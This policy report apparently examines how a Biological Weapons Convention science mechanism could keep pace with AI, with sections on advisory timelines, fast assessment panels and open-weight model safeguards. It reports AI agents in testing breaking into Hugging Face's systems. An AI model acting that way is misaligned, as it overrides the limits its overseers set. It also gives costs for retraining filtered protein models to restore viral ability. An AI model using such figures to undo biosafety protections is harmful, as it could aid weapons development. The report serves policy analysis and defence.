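The records differ on who sends the yearly report. According to Guthrie, the Review Group would report to members each year, and the agreed text included the phrase "through the Review Group". In the transcript, Pakistan's delegate names the Reporting Committee, and Iran withdraws the phrase, which it says it had proposed. The transcript is more likely to be right because it records the exchange just before the agreement, and Guthrie may have been describing an earlier version. The difference matters to governments because a text that had to pass through the Review Group would need the consent of experts from up to 189 countries before members saw it, which would bring back some of the difficulties of the 2018–2020 meetings.

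Russia kept the conference's role under Article XII, and the supporters of yearly reporting got reports that reach members every year. Delegates did this by not naming a meeting, so the text does not settle where members would discuss the reports. Unlike the OPCW, the BWC has no Director-General to respond to each report, and members could receive five in a row without anyone commenting on them.

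Members also seem to have lost the consolidated report. Staff could easily bundle the yearly reports, but nobody would have to reconcile a warning in the first with a reassurance in the fourth. The committee could reconcile them in its last report before the conference, if it had time in its six days. The delay formula used earlier suggests that members need quick updates and slower, fuller assessments for different purposes, but the August text provides only for the updates.

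Whether adding a topic requires consensus is also unsettled. On 21 August delegates agreed that the Review Group would discuss the topics the review conference assigns and any others that "States Parties" approve. If approval requires consensus and the yearly meeting can't reach it, members might have no practical way to add a topic between conferences.

### A model released in March 2028

Suppose that the 2027 review conference ends in mid-December and sets up the mechanism at once, and that on 1 March 2028 a university publishes the weights of a model much better than earlier ones at designing viruses. The table applies the October draft's meeting rules and the August wording on reports. The months of the committee's meetings and the exact dates of the conferences are assumptions.

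| Date | Step | Months after release |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-February 2028 | The 60 days for governments to name their experts run out | Before release |
| 1 March 2028 | The university publishes the model | 0 |
| Mid-March 2028 | The Review Group holds its four-day meeting by this date | Less than 1 |
| May and September 2028 | The Reporting Committee meets for three days each time | 2 and 6 |
| December 2028 | Members have the first yearly report | 9 |
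| Late 2032 | The review conference receives the bundle of reports and can decide | About 57 |

Under the October draft, the Review Group would have missed its first deadline. The group was supposed to meet within 90 days, but governments would have had 60 days to name experts and members another 45 to look at the list, for a total of 105. The August wording seems to fix this by having the group begin work once the 60 days are over.

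An average wait of nine months for advice is a fairly good result. It assumes that the conference put AI and biology on the list of topics, and that the committee accepts new evidence until its September meeting, which leaves about three months for writing. The longest wait would then be 15 months. Under the earlier assumptions about a yearly report, the average wait was 12 months and the longest was 18. With the shorter wait, however, the experts would have only a few months of evidence, and perhaps no peer-reviewed study of the model.

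If the conference had not listed AI, members would have to approve the topic first. Their earliest formal chance would be the yearly meeting in December 2028, if that meeting has the power to approve topics. The Review Group would then take up AI in early 2029 and report to members in December 2029, 21 months after the release.

A temporary working group would be no faster. If the committee recommended one in May 2028 and it took 20 months, as the OPCW's group on AI did from its announcement, it would report in January 2030. That would be just after the December 2029 yearly meeting, so the formal presentation might wait until December 2030, 33 months after the release. A group with a narrow question that finished within ten months, as the Montreal Protocol's task force on CFC-11 did, would report by March 2029. That assumes no member objected to the group or to the people named to it.

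The yearly report would most help governments that are ready to act alone, which would have it nine months after the release. A collective decision might have to wait until late 2032, four years longer, unless members let the yearly meeting make one or call a special conference. Neither the report nor a collective decision could undo the release, because people would have had nine months to copy the weights before the first report. If the developer had kept the model private, the committee could have warned about a possible open release. But open-weight general models have recently trailed closed ones by about four months, so an open equivalent might have appeared in July 2028, before the committee's second meeting.

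### December 2026, 2027 and 2032

As of late November 2026, the Working Group's tenth session was due in Geneva on 7–11 December, according to UNODA. The Meeting of States Parties follows a few days later and must set the dates of the 2027 review conference. By the end of August, delegates had agreed 93.5% of the text, including parts accepted only informally. But on 20 August Meyer told them he had no doubt that delegations would reopen agreed ("green") text in December (United Nations, 2026). They are entitled to, because all agreement so far depends on agreement on the whole text.

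That rule links the science mechanism to subjects unrelated to science. Delegates have to adopt it in the same report as the cooperation mechanism, which many developing countries care about more, and they have kept the wording of the two parallel. In August they were still arguing about whether the treaty should discourage export restrictions, and only the United States opposed letting donors other than member governments pay into the cooperation fund. Russia held back several paragraphs on the science mechanism, including one on reserve experts, until others accepted a paragraph about verification. The science mechanism could therefore fail even if every delegation accepted its text.

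Last-minute agreements do happen in these negotiations, and Guthrie noted that final compromises come only when time is very short. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic in August that delegates would succeed in December. But he warned them that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding" and they would be back where they were in 2021.

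Agreement in December would not start the mechanism, because the 2027 conference has to adopt it. Meyer has warned that some decisions might not take effect until 2032. If the mechanism were among them, the Review Group would first meet in early 2033, and members would have the first yearly report that December, 69 months after the release of the model in the example above.

Individual delegates have begun to ask whether another treaty would serve better. Guthrie thinks the obvious choice would be the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons. It has no article on cooperation, so nobody would have to balance two mechanisms against each other. But scientific advice under the Protocol would support investigations of alleged attacks and probably would not extend to reviewing new AI models.

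## Trials of faster scientific assessment

In 2024, a network of science academies tested a process much like the BWC's proposed advisory mechanism, using AI as the subject. Two international panels have also tried to assess AI quickly enough for governments to use the results. None of the three groups was writing for treaty members who were due to adopt its findings.

### The Trieste exercise

The InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a network of about 150 academies of science, engineering and medicine, ran the rehearsal with the US National Academies. The organisers copied the design that members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) were already discussing, with an open body followed by a small one. They had planned one meeting but decided they needed two to test the design properly, according to the IAP's *Proof of Concept Meeting on a BWC Scientific Advisory Body* (2024).

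The organisers held the open body's meeting online on 14 November 2023, running the same agenda twice that day so that people in distant time zones could take part. The small body met in Trieste, Italy, on 27 and 28 February 2024. It had 38 experts from 32 countries, and the organisers invited another 20 people to observe online. Participants played the roles that a real body would need: a chair, four vice-chairs, two rapporteurs (from Iran and Argentina) and a science adviser to do the drafting.

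After three briefings and a general discussion, the experts split into two groups to discuss how AI might help or harm biotechnology, cooperation and security. The science adviser wrote a draft overnight, and the participants corrected it and accepted a preliminary version before leaving. The organisers thought an established board would take about a month to do the same work. Further comments came by correspondence, and one file name suggests that the text was ready by 10 April, six weeks after the meeting and nearly five months after the online session.

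#### What the experts concluded

The InterAcademy Partnership published the results in *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024). The participants thought that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and biological design tools were both highly relevant to the Biological Weapons Convention. They singled out protein design as immediately relevant, because someone who can quickly design a protein drug might also be able to design a very toxic protein. But AI produces digital files, and making a weapon still requires a laboratory, equipment and skilled staff. The participants knew of no reported attempt to make a biological weapon with AI. Some worried that attention to AI would distract governments from older threats, which may be easier to carry out.

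The experts expected the main themes of their group discussions to stay relevant for at least five years, about as long as the interval between review conferences. That still looks reasonable, but one of their technical judgements lasted less than 19 months. They had listed, as a limitation of biological design tools, that protein design did not scale up to more complex systems such as viruses and microbes. In September 2025 researchers posted the preprint on working bacteriophage genomes that AI models had designed. The experts were not exactly wrong, because bacteriophages are among the simplest viruses and those models had learned from whole genomes rather than only from proteins. But a government relying on that judgement would have needed an update by late 2025.

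#### What the exercise left out

The Trieste group suggested further work rather than trying to write recommendations. Its suggestions included continuous review of AI as a standing agenda item, an introductory guide to AI for governments and a temporary working group on protein design. None of these required anyone to spend money or change a law, so there was little to disagree about.

The group discussions produced conflicting points, that AI tools could narrow the gap between rich and poor countries and that they could widen it. The experts kept both and noted that participants in the optimistic discussion had not considered what the tools cost to use. If delegates in Geneva had negotiated the text, they might have spent days on that paragraph.

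The organisers chose the participants, mainly for their scientific credentials, whereas governments would nominate the experts in the real mechanism. The organisers also assessed the exercise themselves and called it "compelling evidence" that the two-body design is feasible and beneficial. The evidence that both stages are needed is mixed, because the discussion groups in Trieste raised many of the same issues as the online meeting. The experts spent two full days on AI alone, a third of the Reporting Committee's proposed annual meeting time, and produced a list of issues.

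The InterAcademy Partnership later presented the results at a side event in Geneva, where delegates could learn from them but not adopt anything.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report began at the AI summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the work, which summarises research on what general-purpose AI models can do, what risks they pose and how developers might reduce those risks, but does not recommend policies. An interim version came out in May 2024, about six months after the summit and in time for the next one in Seoul. The first full edition followed on 29 January 2025, with contributions from 96 experts, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD.

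The International AI Safety Report stopped including new material on 5 December 2024. Fifteen days later OpenAI announced that its o3 model had done far better than its predecessors on several hard tests, and Bengio had to add a note about it at the front. Eight weeks between cut-off and publication is very quick for a document of nearly 300 pages. With a yearly interval, the delay formula gives an average wait of about eight months and a longest wait of about 14, compared with 12 and 18 under the earlier assumptions.

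In October 2025, Bengio's team published the first Key Update, a much shorter text from a smaller group of writers, explaining that the field was changing too quickly for one publication a year. A second Key Update, on safeguards and risk management, came out in November, and the second full edition followed on 3 February 2026. After the first edition, the team published nothing newer for more than eight months, then released three texts in under four months.

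The October update reported that several leading developers had released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic had done this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, so the advice time was a little under five months. Without the update, governments would have waited almost four months longer, until the February 2026 edition, which repeated the finding.

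Governments could have learned about Claude Opus 4 from Anthropic on the day of its release. The update added the judgement that several companies had reached the same point. That judgement might matter to a ministry with nobody to follow the companies' announcements, but much less to one with its own testing institute.

The yearly editions appeared shortly before the international AI summits held in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, while the Key Updates weren't tied to a summit. The summits produce voluntary declarations, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris one. No government has to respond to the report or put it on an agenda.

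### The United Nations panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the most like a treaty panel of these bodies, because governments created it and wrote its rules. Its 40 members serve three-year terms as individuals, not as delegates. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) calls for one policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report a year. The members may add thematic briefs whenever they think it necessary and, unlike the temporary groups in the BWC's October 2025 draft, need no one's permission to start one. The co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, can update the Assembly up to twice a year.

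#### How long the first report took

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, four months after its members first met on 3 March. In that time they held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the panel had delivered the report "in record time" (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026).

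Governments decided to create the UN panel in September 2024, then took 11 months to agree on its terms and more than five to appoint its members. Its first report came 21 months after the decision, which is about as long as the OPCW's group on AI took to report after it was announced. The UN's preparation took much longer than the OPCW's, but its report was written much faster.

A standing panel has to be set up only once. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI and the testing organisation METR published their investigations on 26 August. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its brief on the incident, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on 21 September, 67 days after the disclosure and less than four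 weeks after the investigations. The panel concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable systems.

That is the fastest advice from an intergovernmental panel in any of these cases, apart from the OPCW's two-day expert meeting, which informed staff rather than governments. But the subject was narrow, and others had already done the forensic work.

#### What it offers the BWC

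The preliminary report has very little on biology. The panel lists the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies by non-state actors among the areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. It concluded that studies show AI lowering the expertise needed for such an attack, but that how far it does so, and under what conditions this could lead to a deliberate pandemic, remains poorly understood. Its list of subjects for future briefs includes the environment, child safety and financial markets but not biological weapons, though the list is open.

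The panel's work does not cover governments' own weapons programmes. The Assembly limited the panel to the non-military domain, which the panel takes to exclude chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military. The panel therefore can't serve as a BWC scientific body, though some of its findings would be useful to one.

#### Who received the report

Every government received the preliminary report on the day it came out. The panel presented it to them less than a week later, at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and other groups that ends with a summary by its co-chairs rather than a decision. In 2027 the co-chairs are to consult governments on "common understandings", which will feed into a wider UN review of digital policy. That review may decide whether the panel continues.

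The United States opposed the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI from the start. In February 2026 it asked for a recorded vote on the appointments and called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay the only other country against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The US objection would have blocked them under the BWC's consensus rule, but the Assembly decides by vote. The panel now advises on an industry led by a country that rejects it. American institutions produced 59 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025, by the panel's own figures.

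| Text | Advice time | Who received it | Power to act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trieste report, 2024 | Nearly 5 months from the online session | BWC delegates, at a side event | None |
| AI Safety Report, interim version, 2024 | About 6 months from the Bletchley summit | Governments at the Seoul summit, and the public | Voluntary declarations |
| AI Safety Report, first Key Update, 2025 | Under 5 months from the release of Claude Opus 4 | Governments and the public | None |
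| UN panel, preliminary report, 2026 | 4 months from the first meeting, 21 from the decision to create the panel | All UN members, at the Global Dialogue | A co-chairs' summary |
| UN panel, brief on Hugging Face, 2026 | Just over 2 months from the disclosure | Governments and the public | None |

### Countries with few experts

A common objection to fast assessment is that it favours people who can set aside other work at short notice to write, and those people mostly work in rich countries and in English. After the Assembly vote, Iran's representative said that the voice of developing countries must be heard, and China's asked the panel to work in a way that reflects the needs of countries at different stages of development.

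To broaden representation, the UN allows no more than two panel members of the same nationality and requires a balance of regions and sexes. The 40 members come from 37 countries, eight of them African. They include Vukosi Marivate, a South African computer scientist who was one of the three speakers in Trieste. Even so, 156 of the 193 UN member states have no national on the panel. IAP balanced its invitations across the UN's five regional groups and arranged visas for those who needed them. The International AI Safety Report has narrower representation, since only about 30 countries nominated advisers to it.

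Still, a slower process may not help the countries left out. The International Science Council (2025) wants a Biological Weapons Convention mechanism to give timely advice to all members, whatever their scientific resources. The UN panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Governments with their own AI institutes can wait for an international report because they already know most of what will be in it, but those without one may have nothing else to go on. For these countries, a quick report that few of their scientists helped to write may be better than a representative one that arrives two years late.

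This holds only if members trust the report. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientific panels need both credibility and political legitimacy, and lose their authority when they fail to balance the two. The Biological Weapons Convention requires consensus, so its members would probably never approve a report that some of them regard as foreign.

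### Less time for checking

Faster assessment also leaves less time to catch mistakes. According to the UN panel's summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new "compared to 1945". The economics chapter gives a figure of roughly 60%, for the United States only, compared with 1940. The error is minor, but an outside reviewer would probably have caught it, and a similar error in a report on pathogens might matter.

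Only the participants checked the Trieste text. The yearly AI Safety Report gets the most thorough review of the three, with comments from government nominees and outside readers, while the short updates presumably get less review. The UN panel published first and left wider consultation with outside experts until afterwards. It labelled the July text preliminary and promised a comprehensive report in 2027. It also said that the text reflected a broad consensus and that no member had to endorse every point. The September brief came out as an "advance unedited version".

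The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed something similar before the panel existed. Working groups would report every six months and release their texts as preliminary drafts as soon as the group approved them, and the yearly report would build on these drafts. Publishing drafts gets advice out early and lets readers find errors. It would be riskier in the BWC, where a delegation could quote a mistaken sentence from a draft for years or use it as a reason to distrust the whole mechanism.

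Britain's representative in the Assembly proposed a different safeguard, urging the UN panel's members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. This takes little time after the initial work, and it would also suit the BWC's committee.

All three groups also summarised research that others had done and checked. The UN panel could draw on the second AI Safety Report, published five months earlier, and cites it when describing the dilemma facing policymakers, who must either act before the evidence is complete or wait until it may be too late. A BWC committee could save months in the same way when reviewing general models, but not biological ones, which rarely come with a risk assessment.

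## Experiments and measurements on open-weight release

People who argue for faster review assume that a developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights. This is true of the copies and largely true of the safeguards inside them. It is less true of what people can do with the copies, because many people who have the weights could not use them to make anything dangerous.

### Copies and refusals

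In mid-2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, downloaded GLM-5.2, an open-weight general model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran the model on its own cloud servers and sent no requests to Z.ai, so the company had no control over how CAISI used it.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this loss of control permanent in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, but also lists the benefits of open release. Users can keep their data private, adapt the model and rely on it, since no provider can change or discontinue it. A laboratory that fears losing access to a foreign company's service benefits from this permanence.

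A published model keeps only the safeguards it learned in training, mainly refusing dangerous requests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones, and in more detail. CAISI scored how fully the model answered, not whether the answers were correct. It treats these results as a lower limit on how easy misuse would be, because it tested the model only through prompts, while anyone who has the weights can alter them. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which a short period of further training restored, at negligible cost, what developers had taught their models to withhold.

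### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can also try to prevent a model from learning dangerous material in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained general language models with 6.9 billion parameters after filtering out text on biology that could help someone cause harm. The filtered models did worse on questions about that material. Restoring the lost performance took up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 305 million tokens (word fragments), which was orders of magnitude more computing than it takes to undo safeguards added after the main training. Maiwald and colleagues describe thorough filtering as the most tamper-resistant protection so far.

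Filtering a model's training data is still cheap to reverse. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one attempt would take about ten hours on a high-end chip, or $50. Their estimate assumes that the person already has suitable text and knows how to train a language model, and they note that some people who might want to do it lack that skill. Filtering also does little about dangerous material that a user puts into the prompt.

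Milder filtering seems to achieve much less. OpenAI reduced the share of biological data when it trained gpt-oss, the open-weight model it published in August 2025. Its researchers expected gpt-oss to do worse on biology than o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had no such reduction. But *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that gpt-oss was "not off trend". A review panel can therefore learn little from a developer's statement that it filtered its data unless the panel also knows how much the developer removed.

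### Protein models trained without viruses

These experiments used models trained on ordinary language. Specialised biological models are smaller and learn from biological sequences, so filtering their training data might work differently. Until October 2026, nobody had trained the same biological model with and without the sensitive data, at several sizes, and then measured how hard it was to undo the filtering.

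Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, tested how removing viral proteins from the training data affects models with the design of ESM-2, the family of protein models that developers most often build on. An ESM-2 model learns by guessing hidden parts of protein sequences. The researchers trained versions at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all the data and others on filtered data. The widest filter removed every viral protein and its close relatives, and the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect people. The researchers then tested how well each model could fill in hidden parts of proteins, predict the effects of mutations, and predict which parts of a folded protein touch each other.

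Filtering worked better on larger models. On the mutation test, a score of 1 means a model ranked the mutations perfectly, and 0 means it ranked them no better than chance. Filtering lowered the average score on viral proteins by 0.07 at 650 million parameters and by 0.12 at 3 billion, but made no significant difference to smaller models. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, compared with 99% as much on other proteins.

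However, the loss was uneven across viral families. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about three-quarters of the largest model's loss in filling in hidden parts, and mutation predictions for some other families hardly changed. A government that saw only the average loss would think the filter protected against more than it did.

The filtered models regained performance at every size when the researchers trained them further on the kind of data that had been withheld. The most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours on one data-centre chip, which would cost $47 to $79. The restored models lost a little of their ability on non-viral proteins, but this loss was far smaller than the gain from retraining.

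Larger models cost more to restore, so filtering might protect much larger models better. The 650-million-parameter version was a little over four times as large as the 150-million version and cost about twelve times as much to restore. If the cost kept growing that steeply, restoring a model of 100 billion parameters, the largest biological model in Epoch AI's count, would cost roughly $20,000 to $30,000, though this is a guess from two data points. That sum might deter an individual, but a government with a secret weapons programme, the main concern of the BWC, could easily pay it.

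The researchers trained each model once, used one design and stopped earlier than ESM-2's developers had. They think longer training would have made the filter more effective. They also left out the cost of finding and preparing sequences, although most relevant protein data is public. But the study may overstate the filter's effectiveness, because they tested only one way of restoring performance and cheaper ones may exist. They judged their result risky enough to withhold the model weights, the filtered data and the code for the further training.

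Earlier work on Evo 2 pointed the same way. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that some of them trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people. This improved its predictions of human viral sequences it had not seen and of which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) also found that Evo 2's data filtering did not always resist tampering. But nobody had an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so these experiments could not show how much of the ability lost to filtering came back.

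### Having a model and being able to use it

The experiments above measure predictions about sequences. Maiwald and colleagues warn that no benchmark yet connects such scores to the ability to cause harm, and someone who has a model's weights would still face several obstacles to making a working weapon.

One obstacle is hardware, mainly for general models. CAISI needed cloud servers with expensive chips to run GLM-5.2. That obstacle doesn't last long, because models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the performance of leading models within a year, according to an August 2025 finding listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Hardware was never much of an obstacle for most biological models, which have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters.

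Using the software also takes expertise, but AI agents may be lowering that obstacle. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes agents that can plan, use other software and carry out complex workflows on their own in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). Someone who could not operate a protein model might therefore get an agent to do it. An open biological model could become more useful to such a person years after its release without anyone changing it, so a panel that judged it harmless might have to review it again.

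Laboratory knowledge has also become easier to get from general models. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers faults in laboratory procedures and often requires knowledge people normally learn at the bench. Expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on average in their own specialities. The non-profit SecureBio, which developed the test, assessed a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The model outscored every human expert on SecureBio's tests of expert knowledge. Its results on longer agentic tasks were strong but less conclusive.

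None of these tests involves growing anything. In May 2026, NTI judged that the gap between what AI can compute and what a laboratory can carry out remained a significant constraint. This is the best argument against treating every open release as an emergency. Copies of a released model are permanent, but the danger they pose depends on equipment, skill and agents. These change after release, and a periodic review can track them.

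### How many biological models are open, and how many have safeguards

Of the 1,196 biological models in Epoch AI's survey, about 23% had open weights, 58% came with the code to run them and 46% with their training data, and these groups overlap. Only 3.8% were available solely through the developer's own servers. The open-weight share looks low for a field in which Maiwald and colleagues describe open release as typical. This may be partly because many academic groups share code and data but not the trained weights. Most of the models are small, so another group could often retrain them.

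Safeguards were much rarer. Epoch AI found one of any kind in 3.2% of the models, and leading general models accounted for over half of those. Among specialised biological models the figure was 1.4%, or about 17 models. About 11 of the 17 used safety training after the main training, and about six filtered their data. In experiments on general models, safety training was the easiest type of protection to undo when the weights were public.

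These figures are approximate. A language model extracted the details from most of the papers, and people checked the 72 notable models and every safeguard it reported. The survey is therefore unlikely to include safeguards that don't exist, but it could have missed some. It also left out papers that readers had to buy individually and covered little of what drug companies build for themselves. Villalobos and Atanasov had earlier found safeguards in fewer than 3% of models, with a higher share among the most capable ones, so practice seems to have changed little.

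A low count of safeguards isn't alarming in itself, because many of these models pose little risk. A review panel would need to know which ones pose more. RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, built a Global Risk Index in 2025 to evaluate advanced biological tools. Zakaria (2026) presented the index in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* and called for structured monitoring. She argued that models that help researchers find drugs could also help someone design a new pathogen or evade existing countermeasures. Epoch AI adapted the index's categories for its own survey. RAND has since followed the index with the *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, which a treaty body could use as a starting list.

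### How long the warning lasts

Several groups have measured the lag between closed and open models, mostly for general ability or for cyberattacks.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI identified the best open-weight model available and the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, the lag used in the earlier calculations. It would have averaged six months if Epoch AI had required the open model's score to be strictly higher. Two weaknesses in the method make the lag look shorter than it is. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. The leading companies also don't always release their best models, so a capability may exist inside a company for some time before outsiders can measure it.

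In July 2026, AISI measured how far open models lagged in cyber skills by comparing them with closed models that had already passed the same tests. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models from four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the cyber lag shortened. But the general lag measured by Epoch AI had lengthened slightly from its average of three months between 2023 and October 2025, so the measurements don't show that all warning times are shrinking.

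| Source | What it measured | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

*How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, found that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. According to the post, the private figure might be too long because testers sometimes run open models through outside hosting companies, which may serve a degraded version. A range of four to ten months therefore covers most of the evidence.

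No one has published such a figure for biology. AISI states that its cyber results don't support inferences about other capabilities, and CAISI tested whether GLM-5.2 would answer biological questions but did not measure how good it was at biology.

OpenAI's work on gpt-oss provides one indirect measurement of how far open models lag behind closed ones. The researchers trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in dangerous areas, and SecureBio ran four biology tests on them. On average these versions matched o3, a closed model that OpenAI had released on 16 April 2025, less than four months before it published gpt-oss on 5 August. They scored only three to five points higher than an open DeepSeek model from late May, which had access to web browsing for the tests. On these tests, open models were therefore close behind o3 within about six weeks of its release. However, OpenAI's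 own experts did the training, and other people might not get as much out of the model. Matching o3 on biology questions also doesn't show whether the model could design a protein.

### Which assessments fit inside the window

A lag of four to ten months is shorter than most of the advice times covered so far. The table uses the earlier formula to calculate the chance that advice arrives in time when the lag is 4, 7 or 10 months. It assumes that each special assessment is requested on the day the capability appears.

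| Assessment | Time to produce | 4-month lag | 7-month lag | 10-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-yearly report | 12 months of writing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Yearly report | 6 months of writing | 0% | 8% | 33% |
| Yearly report, written faster | 3 months of writing | 8% | 33% | 58% |
| Working group at the pace of the OPCW's AI group | 20 months | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Task force at the pace of TEAP's on CFC-11 | 10 months | 0% | 0% | On the last day |
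| Brief at the pace of the UN panel's on Hugging Face | Just over 2 months | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Test of one model by a government institute | About a month or less | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The figures for government institutes come from two cases in 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI dated its assessment 8 July, 22 days later, but the text includes a market value from 17 July, so it probably came out about a month after the release. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) refers to the open release as still to come, so the two institutes seem to have finished within 11 days of the model's release. They tested only cyber skills and called the result preliminary.

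Institutes can start testing even earlier if a developer cooperates. SecureBio had access to early versions of GPT-5.5 for a week, ending two weeks before OpenAI released the model on 23 April 2026. Testing at that stage adds only two weeks of warning, but it takes little effort, and the results of biological tests like these could go to a treaty panel on the day of release.

If the lag is four months and a brief takes just over two, less than two months remain for a decision. Members of the chemical weapons treaty took 17 months to add the new nerve agents to its lists. BWC members could not realistically reach a collective decision in under two months, so timely advice would mainly help individual governments, companies that supply laboratories, and developers who have not yet published. A BWC panel could serve them best by passing on the results of tests that others have already done,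 because few governments have an institute like AISI or CAISI.

### Models that are open from the first day

Treaty bodies get warning before a capability is openly released only if somebody first keeps it private. When a university publishes the weights of a new biological model along with the paper that describes it, people learn what the model can do and can get a copy on the same day, so the warning time is zero. For Evo 2 the warning time was negative, meaning that the weights were available before people learned what the model could do. No review schedule would give treaty bodies advance warning in these cases.

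This could change if the best biological data became private. NTI expects gaps in data to widen the divide between open and proprietary models. If companies trained stronger models on data that universities lacked, those models would appear in closed form first, which would in principle give governments some warning time. But drug companies have little reason to announce what their in-house models can do, so a panel might not know that the warning period had begun.

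For open models, a panel would have to look at what comes before training. Maiwald and colleagues found that their protein models needed data from a viral family to perform well on it and did not easily generalize from other families, which they see as encouraging for data controls. Bloomfield and colleagues propose sorting pathogen data into tiers by risk, so that authorities could protect the most sensitive data. Data sets take years to build, so they suit a slow review much better than model releases do. Controls would not help with viral sequences that are already public, which include most of the protein data collected so far. They would mainly help with new experimental results, such as measurements of how mutations change a virus.

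### What nobody has measured

The most useful missing measurement is the warning time for biology, meaning how long open models take to match the biological capabilities of closed ones. Nobody has run one fixed set of biological tests on every leading open and closed general model at release and published the lag. The materials seem to exist, since SecureBio already compares closed and open models on its own tests, and AISI and CAISI have used the same approach for cyber skills. Specialised biological models would be harder to compare because they are built for different tasks.

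There is even less evidence about how much open models help people. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that leading models now outperform PhD-level experts on written laboratory procedures and on troubleshooting, but it compares their answers, not how well they carry out experiments. To measure how much an open model helps, researchers would have to compare how people with and without one perform on safe laboratory work of similar difficulty, and repeat the trial as models improved.

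## What review has changed after a hazard became public

Nobody can withdraw a published model, but anyone who wants to misuse one still has to obtain DNA, work in a laboratory and get past a country's defences. Governments can still change all three after the release. How much a late review can achieve therefore depends mostly on whether its recommended measures act on these steps or on the model itself.

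### Sorting measures by what they act on

Some measures, such as refusing requests or withdrawing a model, work only while the developer runs the model. Safeguards trained into the weights remain after the weights are published but are easy to remove. The other measures in the table act on things outside the copied weights.

| What the measure acts on | Examples | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
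| The developer's service | Refusals, user records, withdrawal | Fails for every copy already made |
| The weights | Safety training, filtered training data | Holders can usually reverse it at low cost |
| DNA orders | Checks on sequences and customers | Still works, but needs updating |
| Laboratories | Funding conditions, rules for DNA-making machines | Still works |
| Detection and treatment | Diagnostic tests, vaccines, disease surveillance | Still works, and open models can help |
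| Preparedness | Emergency help for a country under attack | Still works |
| The next release | Choice of training data, staged access, hosting rules | Works for later models only |

Open models can help with detection and treatment because they design useful proteins as well as harmful ones. According to *Protein design, generative AI and biological security*, designed proteins can capture a biological agent so a test can detect it, and some groups have already made proteins that bind to influenza viruses or the COVID-19 virus.

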